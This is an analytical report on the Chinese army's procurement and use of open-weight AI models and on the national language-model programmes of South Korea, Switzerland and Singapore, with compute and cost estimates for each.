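The May 2026 document was a request for comments, a stage even earlier than a tender. The list may also contain only part of a longer process. The House report cites a July notice for a cyber training range that uses the same phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", as the March 2025 notice. If both belong to one project, counting them separately would overstate the army's activity.

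Because these models are open-weight, the army mainly pays for chips, servers and the work of connecting a model to military data and networks. Private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into military tools, according to Cheung and Lau. One of the most successful is Shanxi 100 Trust, from a coal-mining region in northern China. Its computers mostly use Huawei processors, and its defence contracts for AI hardware were worth tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars).

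The developers may have no part in such work. A US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions. A tender that names DeepSeek does not prove the company's involvement, because a contractor can install the model without its help. The House committees reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company.

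The hardware requests give an idea of scale. In May 2025 an army research laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. It wanted to use them with a DeepSeek model of 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model of 32 billion. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could fine-tune the larger model on 100 million tokens in about two hours:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

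4.2 × 10^19 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 6,600 seconds

But using all 16 chips for 90 days would give the laboratory only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The request makes sense for a group that wants to adapt and run models, but not for one that wants to train a frontier model.

Other units asked for Nvidia's weaker H20 chips or for time on a supercomputer. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Many other documents required Chinese technology. Reuters also found demand for Huawei chips but could not confirm Jamestown's account of a shift towards contractors that use only domestic hardware. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the tenders do not show how many American chips the army uses.

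### From a tender to a working system

A headline such as "Chinese army uses DeepSeek" may be based on a tender, a scientific paper, a patent or a system that soldiers already have. These are very different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | AI-powered robot dogs that scout together and clear explosives | The army wanted to buy them | Whether anyone supplied them |
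| Award notice | A $5.1 million data system from a state-owned institute | The army chose a supplier | Whether the system worked |
| Research paper | A DeepSeek program that assesses battlefield scenarios | Researchers reported a result | Whether it holds outside their test |
| Patent application | A method for drone swarms to choose targets | Somebody described an invention | Whether anyone built it |
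| Fielded system | Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 drone | The armed forces use it | How much it depends on AI |

The robot dogs are from November 2024, and Reuters could not find out whether the army ever received any. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their battlefield program assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the result, which also doesn't show whether the assessments were accurate.

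The TB-001 is much better evidence of a working system, because the PLA Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. It is also one of the first known cases in which a company that isn't state-owned supplied the Chinese army with a complete military system. But the flights show only that the drone works, because people can make all the important decisions on such missions.

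Public displays can mislead in the same way. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle, the P60, in February 2025. At a parade that September, the army showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Such equipment exists, at least as a prototype, but nobody can tell from a parade how well it would navigate or recognise a target in a war.

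Patents can be especially slow to reflect changes in what researchers use. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The researchers could have bought the A100s before the United States banned their export in 2022, so the ratio doesn't reliably show what the army was buying in 2025.

Research can also be missing from the contract data. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. An army that looked only for large purchases of American AI would miss this work.

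Careful analysts are therefore more confident in some conclusions than in others. Recorded Future (2025), a company that studies security threats, states that the PLA has designed ways to use generative AI for intelligence work, but says only that it has "likely" bought such AI for that purpose. The House committees, though concerned about Chinese models, did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

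There is some evidence of actual use. A senior engineer at a state-owned institute that designs fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Cheung and Lau reported that some military pilot projects were also under way, but called adoption "nascent". They cite Chinese military researchers who worried about one DeepSeek model's unstable and overly aggressive suggestions for targets. Other evaluations found that response times varied and that tests had used too few examples to support firm conclusions.

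### A broad supplier base or scattered purchases?

McFaul and colleagues think the contracts may show that military-civil fusion is starting to work. The army can draw on hundreds of young companies as well as the old arms makers, and can try an idea with a few engineers. It can also move quickly when a better model appears. One unit published a request for DeepSeek in March 2025, soon after the company had surprised American observers. The Pentagon took six months to prepare ChatGPT for its staff, but by then it had put a working system into service, while the Chinese unit had only made a request.

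Open-weight models strengthen this argument because the army can get a very capable model through a small contract. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September 2026 and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An army unit that downloads such a model benefits from research that does not appear in its own budget.

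The opposite reading is that the army is funding many small projects that will never combine into a major capability. If it pays for 100 experiments at the average price of $256,000 and ten work, it has spent about $26 million on ten useful tools, which is a good result. But a ship-tracking program built for one naval unit may not accept another unit's data, and its supplier may have moved on to other customers. Someone then has to pay to connect the tools, maintain them and train thousands of people to use them. Strategic Computing had the same trouble combining its components in the 1980s.

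Follow-on orders would help to decide between these readings. If experiments were succeeding, the army would probably buy the same systems for more units in larger contracts. The average value per notice fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, which does not suggest that small trials were growing into big programmes. However, McFaul and colleagues point out that companies that do well in public contracts can gain access to invitation-only ones. The most successful experiments may therefore disappear from the public data when the army starts to spend heavily on them.

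The contracts show a distributed effort, in which many units choose their own projects and suppliers use different methods. If the army had spent the whole estimated $730 million on chips, at the price xAI paid for Colossus, it would have bought about 21,000, fewer than half the number in Meituan's training cluster. A secret central project to train a military frontier model could still exist. But if it had already produced a model better than the commercial ones, and the army had shared it widely, ordinary units would have had little reason to keep asking for DeepSeek and Qwen.

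## National model programmes in South Korea, Switzerland and Singapore

Smaller countries can use language models trained elsewhere, but some train their own to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies. South Korea pays companies to compete at building a national model, and Swiss public universities have trained one. Singapore adapts other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages.

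### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry began a contest to develop a national AI model in June 2025. It wanted a model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained.

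The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry set aside 10 billion won (about $7.4 million) to buy data for all the teams and 20 billion won for broadcast video. The ministry also promised each team 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help with recruitment, so the state agreed to pay the salaries and research costs of the people Upstage hired from abroad. SK Telecom and Naver got no chips at first because they were renting chips to the government for the other teams.

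Each team's allocation has grown from about 500 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025 to about 1,000 a year later. The latest allocation is worth 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months, according to Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*. That is about $6.80 per chip per hour. The 1,000 chips must be for each team, because if three teams shared them, the rent would be an implausible $20 per chip per hour. If a B200 is as fast as 2.5 H100s and runs at 40% utilisation, 1,000 of them could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. That is less than a sixtieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, though the companies can add their own chips.

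### What counts as built from scratch

LG came first in the opening round in January 2026. The Asia Business Daily reported that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. But the ministry also removed Naver because the company had not trained every part of its model.

Naver's model could handle video and sound as well as text, using encoders that turn recordings into numbers the language model can use. Naver had taken its encoders' weights from an existing open model and left them unchanged. The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, explained the decision to fail Naver in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). He said that teams could use open-source work and that outside encoders were common, but that each team had to start with fresh weights and train them itself. After the evaluation had ended, Naver replied that it had encoders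 of its own and that the borrowed part was small.

The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* says that Naver had fine-tuned foreign models, but according to Ryu, the problem was that Naver had not trained the encoders at all. Critics had also accused Upstage and SK Telecom of failing to credit other people's work properly. The ministry's experts considered this an ethical failing, not a technical one, and let both teams continue.

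If South Korea mainly wants protection from foreign suppliers, the rule is too strict, because nobody can take back encoder weights that Naver has already downloaded. The rule makes more sense as a way to build skills, and Ryu defended it that way, saying that teams should not get a free ride on someone else's training experience. He also promised more specific rules for later rounds, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team has done.

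The ministry then had an empty place to fill. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had lost in 2025, all declined to apply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). The ministry gave the place to Motif Technologies, a start-up it had also turned down in 2025.

### Why the highest-scoring model went out

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had done best on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark that covers programming, science and work as an agent:

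| Team | Score on the index | Final score in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The index used for this ranking counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index gave it an advantage of about four points in the contest. A Korean benchmark counted for 15 points, the opinions of ten outside experts for 35, and tests by users for 25.

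Motif seems to have lost mainly on the user tests. The category scores in Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) imply that it got at least 23.9 points from the two benchmarks, and so at most 41.9 from experts and users, compared with an average of 46.4 for the four teams. The experts' scores for all four teams were within 2.4 points of one another, so most of the shortfall must have come from the users (49 professionals and 185 members of the public).

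Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif asked whether the users had known which company made each model. The ministry, which had agreed the criteria with all four teams beforehand, rejected Motif's objection in September. A country that wants its companies to use a model has good reason to ask users about it, but the contest eliminated the entry that came closest to its target of 95% of the world's best performance.

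LG has since worked on its weak point. In November it offered free access to K-EXAONE 2.5 and said the model's overall performance on 24 tests had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, reports that K-EXAONE 2.5 narrowly beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on three of four agent tests but lost to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on three of four. LG measured these results itself, and Flash is a lightweight model, not DeepSeek's best. The new version supports two languages, down from ten.

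### From a contest to a concentrated programme

Parallel attempts help only if each has enough chips to succeed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, made the ministry doubt that the contest was large enough. Ryu told 안 (2026) in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* that the ministry had consulted companies and experts, who agreed that South Korea would have to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them among teams.

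The government therefore plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier programme in 2027, and wants private investors to match it. The public money alone would be a little under 0.2% of South Korea's GDP of roughly $1.9 trillion, about half the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP. Ryu says competing on equal terms with the richest American companies is unrealistic, and hopes to come close to the best Chinese models.

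Most of the money is for chips. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports a plan to spend 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips and 800 billion won on about a trillion tokens of high-quality data. The chip budget is about $290,000 per chip, eight times what xAI paid per chip for Colossus, so it probably covers much more than the chips. Even if the new chips were no faster than B200s, they could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or two-thirds of what Meituan's cluster in China could do. They should be considerably faster, so Ryu's goal is plausible as far as computing power goes.

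The ministry first considered giving this work to the two winners of the contest. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that a jump from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, according to Newspim's *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자* (2026). Any company can now apply, though the winners will get an early invitation. As of October the government had not decided who would own the result or whether to set up a new company to build it.

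The last three teams in the contest are working until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to choose two in mid-February (ZDNet Korea's *독파모 끝까지 간다*, 2026). On 2 December parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for AI chips, data and training people (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation*), close to what the ministry had requested for the frontier programme. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both efforts are necessary. He told the Korea Times that companies and public bodies would probably choose the frontier model if it succeeded (*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee, 2026).

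### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both models on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

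By the usual rule of thumb, the larger model needed

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team used up to 4,096 chips at once. If those performed like H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken at least 44 days.

The Swiss team was unusually strict about its training data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to collect their pages. The team checked these files in January 2025 and removed text from sites whose owners had objected, including copies that others had made years earlier. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text. In training, it left some tokens out of the calculation of the model's errors, which made it much harder for the model to memorise passages word for word.

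Besides the weights, the Swiss team released the code, data-preparation scripts, tests and copies of the model saved during training, all under permissive licences. Another university can therefore check what went into Apertus or, if it has enough chips, repeat the work.

Its performance was mixed. The table gives some results in per cent, with Meta's and Alibaba's models of about the same size for comparison:

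| Test, before training as a chatbot | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding (average) | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Common sense in many languages (XCOPA) | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.2 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 60.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Apertus did about as well as the other models on tests of language understanding but much worse on tests of knowledge. The last row is awkward for a national model, because a Chinese model answered questions about Switzerland better than Apertus 70B did. The smaller version of Apertus also did better, with 62.1%. After training as a chatbot, Apertus 70B scored 69.6% on MMLU, while a Google model with only 12 billion parameters scored 78.8%.

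These rivals date from 2024 and 2025. Open-weight models such as Zhipu's have improved greatly since then, so the 2025 version of Apertus is almost certainly further behind the leaders now than it was at release.

Even Switzerland's Apertus was trained partly with the help of a foreign model. The team wrote a charter of 11 principles for the chatbot, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy, and surveyed people about them. On average, 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. To train Apertus to follow the charter, the team had Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, grade Apertus's answers. None of Qwen3's weights went into Apertus.

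### Singapore's SEA-LION

SEA-LION would fail the Korean test because AI Singapore, a programme at the National University of Singapore, builds it by further training open-weight models. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), version 3.5 was based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and version 4 on Gemma and, for the first time, Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore trained the Qwen version on about 100 billion additional tokens in seven Southeast Asian languages.

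AI Singapore has since moved from a Chinese base model to an American one. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), its technical report from September, describes two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. An American base may suit customers who worry about proposed US restrictions on Chinese models.

AI Singapore first trained this model on 33.5 billion tokens of questions and answers, reasoning, computer code and translations. The translations went both to and from English, to help the model connect it with each regional language. In the next stage, called distillation, the model answered questions, a much larger Nemotron model scored each token of the answers, and training moved the smaller model's token choices closer to the larger one's. Finally, the engineers merged the result with Nvidia's original model.

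SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven languages that AI Singapore uses, shows how much the larger model gained:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. The smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, improved much less, from 46.9 to 51.6. Performance in Filipino improved although the first stage included no Filipino text, presumably because what the model learned in other languages helped.

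AI Singapore did very little training on the 120-billion-parameter model. The first stage used 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 187 hours, which would cost about $18,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, as many as the Swiss team used, would have taken about 450 times as much compute and cost about $8 million.

But when AI Singapore changed its base model, it also inherited Nvidia's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous one. Processing the same text in these languages therefore takes about five times as much computing, and the model learns less from each token. AI Singapore kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained.

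### What the money bought

The three programmes differ by orders of magnitude in compute:

| | South Korea, one team | Switzerland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or period | Second half of 2026 | Apertus 70B | Both SEA-LION v4.8 models |
| Compute | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP available | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 5 × 10^21 FLOP in the first stage |
| Cost of that compute | $30 million | About $9 million | About $40,000, including distillation |
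| Control over training data | The company's | Complete | Only over the added data |
| Control over design | The company's, within the contest's rules | The universities' | Mostly Nvidia's |

The Swiss figure assumes that renting a chip costs $2 an hour, and the Singaporean figure assumes $3. Neither includes staff or failed experiments, which matter much more in Singapore. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 authors. If each were paid $100,000 a year, their combined annual salaries would be nearly 80 times the cost of renting the chips. Adapting an existing model saves most of the compute but still requires linguists and engineers.

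South Korea has the most capable models of the three, but it spends the most and leaves much of the control to private companies. The Swiss team can account for every stage of its work. Singapore improves its models most cheaply and can start again whenever somebody releases a better base model.

### Should a small state train its own model or adapt one?

The argument for adapting an existing model is that a small state gets a better model for much less money. Qwen2.5 came out a year before Apertus and was already better at answering questions about Switzerland. If the Swiss government had only wanted a chatbot for its citizens, it could probably have built a more capable one by training Qwen further on Swiss text, and kept it for as long as it liked.

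The best argument for training a model from scratch is that companies release open weights for their own reasons and could stop. Singapore's last copy of Nemotron would then fall further behind newer models each year, and people who have only adapted models may not know how to train a large one. Training from scratch also lets a country choose the training data and tokenizer. Someone who adapts an existing model cannot fully check, or easily remove, what the model has already learned.

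Motif had a small research staff, according to the ministry, and had state-funded chips for only about half a year, yet it trained a model that ranked tenth in the world. This is further evidence that a smaller country can do much better than Apertus's scores suggest, at least if it has companies as strong as South Korea's.

How much a country should spend on keeping the ability to train its own models depends on how likely developers are to stop releasing open ones. A run like Apertus, which used about $9 million of compute, gives a team experience of training a large model. A government could pay for one every year or two and use adapted open models for its public services in the meantime. If open releases ended, the country still could not catch up with the leaders quickly, because much larger runs bring problems of their own, but it would at least have people who knew where to start.

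South Korea is betting far more on its frontier programme, with public money alone amounting to about 400 times the cost of Apertus's compute. If the programme reaches Ryu's goal, the country will have a model roughly as good as the best Chinese ones, several of which anyone can download. The benefit would then be independence and experience, which are worth $3.5 billion only if the government has good reason to think that such models will stop being available to download.
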